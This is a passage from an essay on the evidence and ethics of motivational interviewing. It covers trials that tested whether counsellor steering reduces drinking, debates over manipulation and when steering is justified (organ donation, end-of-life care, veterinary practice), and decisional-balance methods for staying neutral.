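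The entry lists a decisional balance, which gives equal attention to pros and cons, among the directive tools of full MI, so that condition was not quite pure steering. Still, the recordings confirmed that clients in full MI produced more change talk than those in spirit-only MI. After eight weeks, all three groups had reduced their drinking by about the same amount.

When the team reanalyzed the data, they found that clients in full MI had cut down faster than the others. In the week after the first session, the extra change talk statistically accounted for the advantage over spirit-only MI, as the technical hypothesis predicts. But the team had not planned this analysis in advance, and the others had caught up by the end.

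In the second, larger trial, Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2017, *Dismantling Motivational Interviewing*) assigned 139 problem drinkers to the same three kinds of condition. The Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* describes the procedure. Everyone got brief advice, including feedback on how risky their drinking was. One group then had four sessions of full MI, another had four of spirit-only MI, and the third was encouraged to cut down without therapy. Participants also reported on their drinking twice a day during four weeks of the study.

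The two kinds of counselling differed as intended. Raters found more direction and more change talk in full MI. They found slightly more empathy in spirit-only MI, so any benefit from empathy would have favoured that group. On average, participants went from about 30 drinks a week to 25, at the same rate in every group. Those who felt most committed in the first week to avoiding heavy drinking cut down more, whatever treatment they received.

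This fits the sceptical view that change talk largely reveals existing motivation. It also fits poorly with the relational hypothesis, since four sessions of skilled listening added nothing to brief advice. The team had expected MI to help less motivated people more than others, but generally found that it did not.

A third experiment shows how hard it is to remove steering. In *Core Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing*, DiBlasi, Tafrate and Kassinove gave each of 72 students with high anger scores a single 30-to-45-minute session of full MI, spirit-only MI or a lesson about how anger works. They found that the type of session had no effect on how often the students opened an online breathing exercise over the following week.

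However, independent raters could not tell full MI from spirit-only MI by how directive it was, and students in both conditions produced more change talk than students who had the lesson. DiBlasi and colleagues therefore ended up comparing two conditions with roughly equal steering, so we can learn little from their result about whether steering works. An experimenter who knows the subject is anger may find it hard not to sound interested when a student mentions wanting to control it, and Carl Rogers apparently had a similar difficulty.

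### How much the small trials leave open

In a small trial, one treatment may work better than another even if both groups have the same average result. With *n* people in each group, the margin of error for an SMD is roughly 1.96 × √(2/*n*). The 2017 trial had about 46 people per group, which gives a margin of 0.41. For Sellman's trial, we can convert the percentages to an odds ratio and then to an approximate SMD. The table applies these calculations to full MI compared with listening, and treats the Morgenstern differences as zero because the groups had similar results.

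| Trial | People per group | Time of final measure | Rough SMD for steering | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellman and colleagues, 2001 | about 40 | 6 months after treatment | 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.93 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 2012 | about 30 | 8 weeks after starting | about 0 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 2017 | about 46 | 8 weeks after starting | about 0 | −0.41 to 0.41 |

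The three trials are all compatible with an SMD of either 0.2 or zero, even though they seem to disagree. Adjusting for how much people drank beforehand would narrow the ranges somewhat, but not enough to choose between these values. The Morgenstern trials do make it unlikely that steering has an effect anywhere near the 0.77 that Hettema and colleagues once reported for MI as a whole.

The 2017 trial could miss an effect that might matter to a patient. If weekly drinking had a standard deviation of 12 drinks (an invented figure), an SMD of 0.41 would be about five drinks a week, as much as the average participant cut down. A simple comparison would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.2, far more than in any trial that has removed the steering.

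When drinking was measured may also matter. Sellman and colleagues measured it over the six months after treatment, but Morgenstern's team stopped at eight weeks, and in the 2017 trial the last session was in week eight. A benefit that took months to appear would have shown up only in Sellman's Christchurch trial.

The choice of participants may also have limited MI's effect. Morgenstern's team recruited people who had volunteered to drink less and excluded those whom a court had ordered into treatment. MI is supposed to resolve ambivalence, and some of these drinkers may have had little left. The daily reports and the feedback could also have helped every group, leaving less for the counselling to add. Participants did not cut down during a week of reporting before treatment, which suggests that the reports alone were not responsible, but the reports and feedback together could still have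 been.

Two other trials in Case Western Reserve University's *Summary of Studies* (2024) bear on this objection. In 2017 Walker and colleagues reported on 242 American soldiers with untreated alcohol problems. Six months after a single session, those who had MI with feedback were drinking less per week than those who had education, and fewer of them still met the criteria for alcohol dependence. That suggests MI can help people who are not already in treatment, though not that steering was the reason.

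The other trial, by Morgenstern's team in 2021, found no advantage for MI. The team worked with 160 drinkers and compared MI with further advice for those who had not responded to brief advice. MI should have done better in this group if advice had looked as good as MI only because the earlier volunteers were easy to help.

### If steering adds little

I think the steering in MI has at most a small effect on how much people drink weeks or months later, and it may have none. Four hours of expert steering towards a goal the drinkers already shared made no measurable difference by the eighth week. This should reassure critics who fear that MI counsellors can talk clients into a different life.

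The same result weakens the case for steering. A counsellor who favours one side of a client's ambivalence usually justifies it by the good it does, such as a longer life for the client or a more present parent for their children. There is less reason to favour one side if clients do as well with a counsellor who listens to both. If they do as well with brief advice, a clinic needs a reason to pay for four hours of counselling. Sellman's trial is the main reason not to conclude yet that the longer counselling isn't worth paying for.

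These trials don't prove that steering is harmless everywhere, because they measured drinking, which a client has to decide about again every evening, long after the session. None of them tested a decision that someone may settle before the conversation ends, such as whether to sign a contract, make a donation or agree to an operation. The experiments on client speech show that a counsellor can shift what people say within minutes, and the 2012 trial hints at an effect on behaviour in the first week. An influence that wears off in a week would still last long enough to affect a decision made during the conversation.

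## Deciding whether to steer

A counsellor who asks "Why would you want to drink less?" has already taken a side. The counsellor therefore has to decide whether to steer after learning what the conversation is about but before asking the first evoking question. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, places this decision in focusing, where counsellor and client settle on a change goal. A counsellor who deliberately favours no outcome, whatever their private opinion, is in *equipoise*. In Miller's view, the term makes no sense until there is a goal to apply it to.

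Equipoise is easy to confuse with equanimity, Miller's word for the balanced, unpushy manner that MI requires in every conversation. A counsellor can steer with equanimity, so a client may be wrong to take the gentle manner as a sign that the counsellor has no preference. Counsellors themselves may not know whether they are steering. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (Miller, 2012), his closing remarks at the same symposium, Miller suspects that clinicians often give the question little thought.

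### The exchange of 1994 and 1995

Miller raised the ethical question himself in a 1994 article, *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*. He started with the awkward case of a therapist who sees a problem and a need for change in someone who does not. The therapist could do nothing or, at the other extreme, coerce the person. Miller presented MI as a middle way, in which the therapist draws out the person's own motivation by showing that the problem behaviour conflicts with something they value more. He thought ethical concerns arose when the therapist's strategy seemed not to match the person's readiness to change.

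Miller answered the charge that this is manipulative by separating what the word describes from the disapproval it expresses. As a description, "manipulative" could mean that MI is good at changing behaviour, that it changes people who never asked to change, or that it works in ways they may not notice. None of these is wrong in itself. Good teachers change behaviour, and a doctor may bring up smoking with a patient who came about a sore knee. But the last meaning is a problem for MI, because a client who does not know that the counsellor is repeating only some of his remarks cannot take this into account.

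Jacqueline Withers replied in *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?* (1995). She questioned whether MI raises any ethical issues that other psychological therapies do not, and suggested separating the goals of therapy from its means. A therapist can pursue a bad goal honestly, such as by openly urging a healthy client to pay for a residential clinic, or a good goal dishonestly, such as by frightening a smoker with an invented test result.

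A second reply, *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts* (Seager, 1995), treated the criticism of Miller as an example of psychology's old conflict between behaviourism and psychoanalysis. Seager found Miller's defence persuasive, at least against the insulting sense of "manipulative", and wanted the two camps to talk to each other more. That conflict may explain why the subject annoyed psychologists, but it does not help a counsellor decide what to do with a client.

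Miller (1995) answered both in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*. He thought it difficult to judge a method ethically apart from its goals and the context in which people use it. That is true, since questions that would be kind in a smoking clinic could be disgraceful in a car showroom. But it does not settle whether a counsellor with a worthwhile goal may lead a client towards it without the client noticing. Miller also hoped that a better understanding of how MI works would inform the debate, but 30 years later researchers still disagree about how it works.

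### Miller's scale of cases

At the 2010 symposium in Stockholm, Miller went through a series of imaginary clients and considered how far he would want to steer each one.

| What the client is considering | Miller's inclination |
|---|---|
| Whether to have children | Stay out of it |
| Whether to use condoms (an adolescent) | Somewhat drawn to steering |
| Injecting a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine | Steer, particularly if he works in an addiction centre |
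| Driving while drunk | Steer, partly to protect other people |
| Playing Russian roulette (a soldier, in his spare time) | Steer, with more urgency |
| Finding new victims (a sex offender) | Steer |

Miller offers no rule for placing a client on this scale. Further down it, the danger grows, the client's decision starts to affect others, and fewer people would defend the alternative. The counsellor's job also matters, because an addiction centre expects its staff to favour giving up drugs. The cases at either end are easy because all these considerations support the same answer.

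The first case, from Miller's 1983 paper, is a client deciding whether to have children. Miller says a counsellor could easily sway the client either way without realising. He considers the choice none of his business, so the counsellor has to take active care not to influence it.

Theresa Moyers suggested to Miller what he calls the "waitress test". The counsellor imagines a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion about what this client does. She would presumably object if the client were a drunk driver. The test is a good way to catch a counsellor who uses neutrality to avoid an uncomfortable conversation.

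The test is less good at identifying the choices that belong to the client. Some taxpayers would like a counsellor to talk a client on benefits out of having a fourth child, which Miller would refuse to do. His judgement also departs from the test when a client is deciding whether to leave a violent partner. Most waitresses would probably tell the client to leave. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, in which Miller and Rollnick answer practitioners' questions, Miller calls this a moral choice on which he would ordinarily stay neutral, although he puts safety first and admits that the urge to say "Get out!!" is powerful.

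In the same discussion, Miller says he does not use the evoking side of MI with his own children or his wife, because he is not detached enough from what happens to them. His warning is useful for professionals too, because a counsellor who badly wants a particular outcome is poorly placed to judge whether the client should want it.

Miller noticed that people are uncomfortable with the idea of influencing someone's decision, especially when the person is unaware of it. He said that salespeople do not share this worry, and that people who work with offenders do not agonise over steering them away from crime. Psychotherapists do worry, but influence their clients anyway. He recommends that therapists become aware of their influence and use it deliberately. That helps the therapist, but it does not address the worry about the client, who may be as unaware of the influence as before.

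Miller's partial answer to this is that anyone who walks into a smoking clinic knows what the staff are hoping for. But a smoker who knows the goal may not know the method. He may expect a lecture and be ready to discount it, without expecting the counsellor to follow up only some of his answers.

### What the founders rule out

In 2009, Miller and Rollnick gave three examples of unethical uses of MI: selling a product, filling private treatment beds and getting consent to take part in research. A diamond company later advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it understand how to get people to buy. In *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, Miller and Rollnick responded that nobody should ever use MI to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider.

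The client might still gain in some of these cases. A heavy drinker may need the treatment bed, and a research participant may get a better drug. These uses are wrong because the counsellor has chosen the goal for someone else's benefit. But the ban on benefiting the provider goes too far if read literally, because it would stop a clinic from steering patients towards quitting smoking if it earns a fee for each one who quits. A more workable test is whether the counsellor would favour the same outcome if the provider gained nothing from it.

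The founders are also inconsistent about benefits to other people. In 2009 they required the change to be in the client's own interest, not in the interests of "another person, service, or organization". Yet Miller would steer the drunk driver partly for the sake of everyone else on the road. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing* he mentions, without objecting, that activists have begun to use MI to encourage blood donation and recycling. A blood donor gains little except the satisfaction of having helped. If that satisfaction is enough to put donating blood in the donor's interest, it should also be enough to put joining a medical trial in the participant's interest, but Miller and Rollnick put medical trials on the forbidden list.

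### Can MI work against a person's values?

The founders' main defence is that MI can't steer clients towards a goal they don't care about. The 2013 edition of their textbook says that MI has no basis for working unless the change is "in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values". On this view, the counsellor only brings out a conflict between what clients do and what they care about, and there is no such conflict if the goal means nothing to the client.

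Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, find this implausible. They think that reinforcing any remark a client makes may influence what the client does, even if the remark doesn't express a deeply held value. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, describe how such influence could do harm. A counsellor who keeps returning to the reasons for a choice may play down good reasons against it, so the client decides without thinking it through. Black and Helgason call influence manipulative when it subverts and insults a person's powers of decision, a definition they take from the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson.

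Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Miller. In his 2010 talk he said that people who find themselves arguing for a position on something important, without obvious coercion, are likely to move towards it. He called the result "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He would not need to be so careful with a client who is deciding whether to have children if MI brought out only what people already wanted.

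The founders' argument also has a gap. Suppose a woman wants a child and also wants to finish training as a surgeon, and doing both at once would be hard. Having a child now and waiting are each consistent with some of her values, so a counsellor could steer her either way and still meet the founders' condition. The condition protects people who have no reason to change, but not the ambivalent people MI is meant for.

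A better argument for the founders' view is that MI often fails. Black and Helgason accept that its failures, even with proficient counsellors, support the idea that MI needs some existing motive to work on. But other clients may still have been manipulated. To find out whether a counsellor manipulated a particular client, we would need to know what the client valued before the conversation, and usually nobody has recorded that.

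The founders could also point out that the reasons the counsellor leaves out are the client's own. Martin will not forget his friends at the bar because a counsellor doesn't mention them. In this respect, selective reflection is milder than hiding a fact from someone who has no other way to learn it.

*Empathy, social media, and directed altruistic living organ donation* (Moorlock and Draper, 2018), an article about emotional appeals for kidney donors, offers a way to weigh these points. It borrows a test from the ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, under which influence compromises autonomy more if it is hard to resist and if it interferes with the person's understanding of the issue. MI does fairly well on understanding, provided the counsellor tells the truth, but worse on resistance, because people find it hard to resist an influence they have not noticed.

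Steering is easier to resist when the person has time before acting on it. Moorlock and Draper note that a kidney donor goes through a long medical assessment, so someone who volunteers in a rush of sympathy has weeks to reconsider. A client has the same protection if the MI session takes place a month before the decision, but not if they sign a form at the end of the session.

The two sides now agree on more than they once did. In a joint article, Miller, his critic Lisa Forsberg and their colleagues accept that counsellors influence what clients say, and they plan a further article on the ethical criticisms.

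### Why good intentions do not settle the goal

If MI can move people towards goals that are not good for them, the counsellor needs a way to tell which goals are acceptable. The MI spirit includes respect for the client's autonomy and compassion for them, but Black and Forsberg argue that neither is enough.

Black and Forsberg imagine a bookmaker who uses MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets. The thrill-seeker wants to bet, so the bookmaker can claim to be respecting his autonomy. Respect for autonomy can also rule out acceptable steering. A man with HIV might not want to tell his sexual partner, but they think it is acceptable for a counsellor to steer him towards telling her.

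Compassion would stop the bookmaker, who wants a profit, but not an oncologist who sincerely and mistakenly believes that a patient needs another round of chemotherapy. Compassion concerns motives, and people with excellent motives can be wrong about what is good for someone else.

Using both principles together does not help when they conflict, because the MI spirit does not rank them. Suppose the oncologist is right about the chemotherapy, but the patient has thought about it and refuses. Compassion is a reason to try to change the patient's mind, while respect for autonomy is a reason to leave the patient alone.

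The founders might reply that the counsellor should stop because the person has refused. But if a stated wish not to change were always reason enough to stop, counsellors could rarely begin MI with people who see no problem, the people Miller was writing about in 1994.

The founders respond differently to this conflict. When a practitioner asked about the tension between a client's well-being and autonomy, Miller answered that autonomy is a fact, because people can and do make their own choices. Rollnick answered, "That tension is for real." He imagined a woman who is addicted to heroin, earns her living through prostitution and loves her daughter. He said he would not feel the need to disguise his advice. He would work hard on the relationship, ask permission to give the advice, and then respect what she chose. Rollnick's answer is better for this problem because it lets the woman see what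 he wants and argue with it.

Black and Forsberg conclude that counsellors deciding whether to steer have to look outside MI. They have to consider how much the client or other people would benefit, how far the conversation is likely to respect the client's autonomy, and how the social setting affects both. Black and Forsberg do not think individual practitioners or institutions should decide this alone, which leaves open who should. They also accept that some risk of manipulation may be worth taking for a large enough benefit, and that the alternatives to MI may be worse.

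Their HIV examples show that the decision to steer can depend on whether someone else is at risk. If a client has a partner who could catch the virus, they would steer towards telling the partner, since staying neutral would imply that exposing someone without their knowledge is a legitimate choice. If the client is deciding whether to tell a sister who is at no risk, they would generally stay neutral, because she may be supportive, but the news may also spread and lead to discrimination or even violence.

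Sometimes a counsellor has to change the goal. Normally the counsellor would steer a patient towards taking HIV medication regularly. But taking it irregularly can make the virus drug-resistant, so Black and Forsberg suggest that with a patient who keeps missing doses, it may be right to discuss whether to take it at all.

### Asking a family for a relative's organs

When someone dies in hospital, the staff may ask the family to agree to organ donation. Black and Forsberg (2014), in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, expected that MI could modestly but significantly increase the number of families who agree. They could not guarantee that staff would never use it manipulatively, but still judged using MI permissible and proposed a trial in countries where the public widely supports donation.

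There are good reasons for their conclusion. The organs may save several lives, and the relatives face no surgery. A refusal is also as final as a consent, because nobody can donate the organs after the funeral. But the relatives are grieving and have little time, and the people who benefit are strangers. If Miller and Rollnick are right that a counsellor should not use MI to obtain consent to research, it is hard to see why a hospital may use it to obtain consent to donation.

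The condition about public support presumably makes it more likely that staff are steering families towards something the families believe in. But it offers less protection than it seems to, because most families who support donation will agree without steering. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 families would favour donation after careful thought and 20 would not. When the hospital first asks, 72 of the 80 agree, and so do 4 of the 20. Steering can add consents only from the other 24 families, 16 of whom would oppose donation after careful thought.

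If the figures were different, most of the refusals might come from shock, and steering would then help more families than it misled. Researchers could test this in a trial, but they would have to ask the families some months later whether they still agreed with their decision, rather than count consents. The hospital would also have a much better reason to steer if the dead person had signed up as a donor, because staff would then know what that person wanted.

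The rules are stricter when the donor is alive. Zuckoff and Dew (2012), in *Research on MI in Equipoise*, describe a programme for people who have agreed to donate a kidney or part of their liver but still have doubts. The donor is healthy and has nothing to gain medically. More than 95% of donors say they would do it again, but 24% report significant psychological distress afterwards, and donors who had doubts beforehand tend to do worse. Zuckoff and Dew think it would clearly be unethical for a counsellor to try to steer a donor towards or away from donating.

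Their counsellors therefore begin in equipoise, and promise not to tell the family, the recipient or the transplant team what the donor says. If it becomes clear that the donor wants to go ahead and is only nervous, the counsellor switches to ordinary MI to strengthen that decision. The counsellor does the same for a donor who has decided against donating, and stays neutral with one who is truly undecided.

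This arrangement is attractive because the donor chooses the direction before the steering begins. But it depends on the counsellor staying neutral for long enough at the start. If the counsellor asks a nervous donor mainly about the sick brother, the donor will sound as if they want to go ahead.

### Telling relatives that a patient is dying

Black and Helgason consider patients who know they are dying and have not told their families. Relatives who are unprepared for a death seem to suffer more afterwards. In a Swedish study of 691 widowers, those least prepared for their wives' deaths had more anxiety and sleep problems four to five years later. A doctor who tells the family without the patient's consent breaks the law in many countries, so one remaining option is to use MI to encourage the patient to tell the family or let the doctor tell them.

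Kathryn Pollak and colleagues argued in 2011 that MI cannot be directive in palliative care, because there is no objectively correct answer about what makes a good death. Black and Helgason think this goes too far, since some deaths are plainly bad for the patient. But they accept that an outsider cannot easily say that telling the family would be better for the patient, who may be estranged from them or may want to keep hoping.

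Persuading patients to talk about their illness might still help their relatives. Black and Helgason are reluctant to rely on that, because doctors are supposed to put the patient first. The evidence is also indirect. The Swedish study found that unprepared widowers did worse, not that persuading more women to talk about their illness would have helped their husbands.

All this favours neutrality, and Black and Helgason agree that neutral counselling would be preferable, other things being equal. But they object on practical grounds, comparing neutral counselling to walking a tightrope and steering to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where a slip means only wet feet. Staff who promise neutrality and then steer by accident have misled the patient. They therefore conclude that steering may be permissible, provided that the interviewer is open about the aims and methods and the patient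 consents, though they are not certain that consent would excuse any manipulation that occurred.

The requirement of openness is sound, but the tightrope comparison does not justify steering. A tightrope walker who loses balance falls, whereas a conversation can be slightly one-sided. A counsellor who tries to be neutral and slips a few times probably leaves the patient freer than one who steers on purpose. The counsellor can also avoid making a false promise by saying, for example, "I'll try to give both sides a fair hearing, and please tell me if I don't."

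### When the benefit goes to an animal

Gates and colleagues call it a "proxy motivation problem" when the owner has to change and the animal benefits. An owner who puts a dog on a diet has to pay for the food, resist the begging and give up some of the pleasure of feeding it. The founders' rule that a change must be in the client's own interest was not written for such cases, and a vet who followed it strictly could hardly use MI at all.

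Gates and colleagues want vets to openly acknowledge the burden on owners, and not to treat their doubts as an obstacle. An owner may have weighed that burden reasonably. Someone who declines a treatment because they cannot afford it is not ambivalent in the sense MI requires, and an owner who refuses euthanasia on religious grounds is expressing a value, which the vet should respect.

They also suggest that vets help owners connect the change with something they care about, such as being a responsible owner. This could easily go wrong, because an owner who is short of money may take this to mean that responsible owners pay for the expensive treatment.

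They list informed consent among the ethical issues, but they ask less of vets in practice. In their example, the vet thinks a new drug is the safest and most effective treatment for a dog's skin disease, but the owner cannot afford it and asks about cheaper ones. They say the vet should follow the owner's lead, as long as the animal's welfare does not suffer, or be open about the disagreement. Being open tells the owner which drug the vet prefers, but not that the vet may have been picking out and repeating every remark in favour of it. Informed consent to the method would seem to require telling the owner that too.

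This is more serious when money is involved, since some vets earn more when they bring in more revenue and some corporate practices set targets. Gates and colleagues warn that such incentives can influence a vet's recommendations without the vet realising, and they regard the MI spirit as the main safeguard. But like the oncologist, a vet on commission can feel compassion for the dog and still be wrong about the drug.

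The animal's interests can also be so urgent that MI is the wrong method. Gates and colleagues say that if an animal is clearly suffering or neglected, the vet should set MI aside and address the problem directly. Euthanasia is a harder case because the owner cannot reverse it if the vet has guided them to a decision too soon, and a vet with weak MI skills may apply pressure that neither the vet nor the owner notices. Yet the animal may be in pain while the owner takes time to decide.

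Gates and colleagues recommend that vets keep asking themselves whose interests they are serving, whether they are working within their competence, and whether the collaborative style is hiding a duty to be more direct. These are sensible questions, but counsellors are poor judges of their own MI skills, so a colleague who listens to a recording would be a better check than the vet's own answers.

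### What to settle before the first evoking question

A counsellor who is deciding whether to steer needs answers to five questions:

- **Whose goal is it?** If the client brought it, steering helps with something the client asked for. If it came from a wife, a court or the hospital, the counsellor should say so and find out whether the client wants to work on it.
- **Who benefits?** If it is mainly someone else, the client should know that before talking about reasons to do it. If it is mainly the counsellor or the employer, the counsellor should not steer.
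- **How certain is the benefit?** Almost nobody doubts that a man would be better off if he stopped injecting heroin and methamphetamine. No counsellor knows whether a couple would be happier with a child.
- **Can the person reverse the decision?** Martin can return to the bar tomorrow, but a donor cannot take back a kidney. The counsellor also has to consider whether a refusal would be final.
- **What does the person know about the method?** The client may know what the counsellor hopes for and still not know how the counsellor is choosing what to ask and repeat.

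We cannot decide by adding up the answers. The diamond company's use of MI on its customers would be unacceptable even if it were open about the method, and a serious danger to other people can justify steering someone who never wanted the goal. The decision is difficult when other people would clearly benefit and the client might not, as when a hospital asks a family to donate a relative's organs. In such cases the counsellor has good reason to stay neutral unless the client has already shown which way they are leaning.

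The last question is the easiest to act on. A counsellor in a smoking clinic could take ten seconds to say, "I'd like you to stop, so I'll be asking more about your reasons for stopping than your reasons for smoking. If you'd rather look at both sides equally, we can do that." A counsellor who fears that saying this would spoil the method is relying on the client not to notice the steering, which makes the charge of manipulation hard to answer.

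## How to question without steering

A counsellor who has chosen equipoise usually uses a *decisional balance*, in which counsellor and client give equal attention to the arguments for and against each option. Miller and Rollnick included it in their 1991 textbook as part of MI. By 2013 they were advising against it when the counsellor hopes an ambivalent client will change, and recommending it when the counsellor wants to stay neutral.

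### From two columns to four boxes

In 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley asked his friend Benjamin Franklin for advice on a difficult decision. Franklin replied by explaining how he made such decisions. He thought they were difficult mainly because the reasons come to mind at different times, so a person leans one way and then the other. He therefore divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and spent three or four days writing down reasons as they occurred to him. Then he estimated their weights and crossed out those that cancelled, such as one strong pro and two weaker cons. He looked at what was left, waited another day or two in case he had forgotten something important, and decided.

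Franklin did this alone. In *Decision Making* (1977), the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned it into something a counsellor could do with a client. For each option, the client lists practical gains and losses, then those involving feelings and values. The client does this once for themselves and once for other people, which makes 16 boxes for a choice between two options. Janis and Mann's counsellor had no preferred outcome and wanted clients to think thoroughly enough not to regret the decision later.

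Researchers who analysed people's answers later reduced the grid to the four boxes that most counsellors now use. Suppose Nadia, who is 34, cannot decide whether to have a child. Her table might begin like this:

| | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | "I'd love to watch someone grow up." | "I'd have to turn down jobs abroad." |
| Not having a child | "I can go wherever I like." | "I might be lonely when I'm old." |

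The short version is easier to fill in, but it has two drawbacks. Nadia's jobs abroad and her freedom to go where she likes are nearly the same reason, so anyone who only counts the entries will count that reason twice. And if she adds that her mother longs for a grandchild, the table has no separate place for it. Janis and Mann would have put it under gains to other people.

### What the counsellor has to balance

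Filling in the table evenly is easier than keeping the whole conversation even. In Miller's account of equipoise, the counsellor has to give both sides equal attention in the questions, requests to say more, affirmations, reflections and summaries, all of which an MI counsellor normally uses selectively. The invented figures below show how a session with Nadia could go wrong.

| What the counsellor did | About reasons to have a child | About reasons not to |
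|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 2 | 2 |
| Requests to say more | 4 | 1 |
| Affirmations | 2 | 0 |
| Reflections | 7 | 3 |
| Points in the summary | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 8 |

The counsellor asked the same number of questions about each side and would probably remember the conversation as fair. But 19 of the 27 acts (70%) concerned reasons to have a child. When Nadia said she would love to watch someone grow up, the counsellor asked her to describe it, but only nodded and moved on when she mentioned her freedom. The counsellor also praised her patience with her nephews but not the years she had put into her career. To restore the balance, the counsellor could ask what she would do with her freedom, acknowledge what she has achieved at work, and include both in the summary.

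A count like this is crude, since one long reflection can matter more than three short ones. It also doesn't settle what equal attention means when the client has more to say on one side. Suppose Nadia makes 12 remarks in favour of having a child and 4 against. If the counsellor reflects half of each, she hears six reflections in favour and two against. If the counsellor reflects four of each, she hears all of her doubts repeated but only a third of her hopes. Decisional balance calls for something closer to equal numbers, because the counsellor is supposed to explore both sides equally. That could make Nadia feel more evenly divided than she was before. The counsellor can at least explain the approach to her: "You've said a lot about wanting a child, so I'm going to ask more about the other side."

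The order of the questions matters too. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, explains that in the "running head start" the counsellor first hears out the case for staying the same, because this may make the client less defensive about the case for change. He knows of no solid evidence that this works. Even so, a counsellor could ask one question about each side and be using both to steer. A neutral counsellor can let Nadia choose which side to start with, then summarise the two sides in the opposite order.

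### Why meaning to be neutral is not enough

Charles Truax's 1966 study suggested that Carl Rogers steered his clients, although Rogers said he did not try to. According to *MI and Psychotherapy*, Truax took exchanges from 20 of Rogers's sessions, in which Rogers spoke, the client replied and Rogers responded. Five psychotherapists who did not know what Truax expected to find rated the exchanges. Rogers was reliably more empathic and accepting after certain kinds of client remark, and clients made more of those remarks as the session went on. He seemed to be encouraging statements that favoured change or showed a client thinking well of themselves.

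Rogers may not have caused the increase, because clients who were getting better might have talked that way anyway. But whatever caused it, he was responding selectively, and according to Miller he was unaware of this and denied it. If Rogers could not tell, a counsellor with strong feelings about children should have someone else listen to a recording and count the counsellor's responses, rather than rely on having tried to be fair.

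### Equal attention has effects of its own

Most research on decisional balance has tested it as a way to get people to change, usually to drink less. These trials can show whether the procedure leaves people unchanged, but not whether it helps them choose well.

In the largest trial, *Brief Motivational Interventions for Heavy College Drinkers* (2006), Carey and colleagues randomly assigned 509 students to a basic motivational session, the same session with a decisional balance added, or no session. Half the students in each group also had a detailed interview about their recent drinking, which by itself reduced how much they drank a month later. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* reports that the basic session improved every measure of drinking at one month compared with the control group, but the session with a decisional balance did not. Carey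 and colleagues suspected that listing the benefits of drinking had reminded students of them.

Miller takes this as a sign that decisional balance weakens MI. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The session without decisional balance did better than the control group and the session with it did not, but this doesn't show that the first session did better than the second. Students who had either session also kept their reductions in risk.

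In a smaller trial, Collins and Carey (2005) assigned 131 at-risk student drinkers to a half-hour decisional balance with an interviewer, a written one, or an assessment only. The groups' drinking did not differ significantly after two weeks or six months. *MI and Psychotherapy* also describes a 2003 study of 86 university staff and students who wanted to exercise more. Weighing the pros and cons had no benefit on its own, but people who also planned when and how to exercise did more of it.

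*Reducing heavy drinking in college males with the decisional balance* (LaBrie, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) describes an apparent success. A month after discussing the pros and cons of drinking, the men drank on fewer days and drank less each time. Their sexual behaviour, which the interviewer had not discussed, stayed the same. LaBrie and colleagues concluded that a decisional balance could work as a brief treatment on its own. However, after going through both sides, the interviewer had returned to each man's most important reasons for drinking less and asked him to elaborate on them. Miller calls this second step essentially MI, and thinks it may have undone the damage of the first. The study can't show which step helped, because the men went through both.

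At least one result is hard to reconcile with Miller's view. LaBrie, Thompson and Earleywine used a decisional balance about condoms with 41 college men who seldom used them, and the men's motivation and condom use both went up. The study had no proper control group, so the men might have changed without the exercise.

Two studies also link weighing pros and cons to relapse or heavier drinking, but neither assigned people at random to do the weighing, so it may not have been the cause. One followed 659 problem drinkers who had cut down a great deal in the year after treatment. Those who said that weighing the pros and cons was one of their reasons had more than twice the risk of relapse. In Project MATCH, outpatients whose counsellors did more to explore ambivalence later drank more heavily. People with serious doubts have more reason to weigh things up, and they give their counsellors more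 ambivalence to explore, so the doubts may have caused both the weighing and the drinking.

Experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) avoid this problem and help explain the mixed results. Participants considered the good and bad consequences of pursuing a real goal of their own. Those still deciding whether to pursue the goal became less committed to it, while those who had already decided to pursue it became more committed, perhaps because thinking about the drawbacks made them defend their choice. In the last of the four experiments, the change in commitment also predicted how much people later did to pursue the goal.

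A 1997 trial with fitness centre members who were already attending fits the second half of this pattern. Those who had a phone call to go through the pros and cons of attending kept up their attendance better than those who discussed smoking or had no such call.

So a counsellor can treat both sides equally and still change what the client wants. An hour spent on both sides may make Nadia less keen to have a child if she is leaning towards it but undecided, and surer if she has privately made up her mind. A neutral counsellor can promise to give both options the same attention, but cannot promise that Nadia's preference will stay the same.

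In counselling about drinking, a loss of commitment to change is a bad result because the counsellor wanted the client to change. It is harder to call it a bad result if Nadia's wish for a child weakens. If an hour's thought is enough to weaken it, she may be glad she did that thinking before deciding.

### Organ donors with doubts

In Zuckoff and Dew's programme for living organ donors, counsellors welcome either decision and aim to help the donor feel less torn.

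Donors have many reasons to feel torn besides fear of the operation. A family may ask one member outright, or the patient may remark that nobody has come forward yet. Some donors are estranged from their families and hope that giving an organ will win them forgiveness. Others never quite decide. They agree to the first tests, keep going with the process, and at some point feel they have to go through with the donation.

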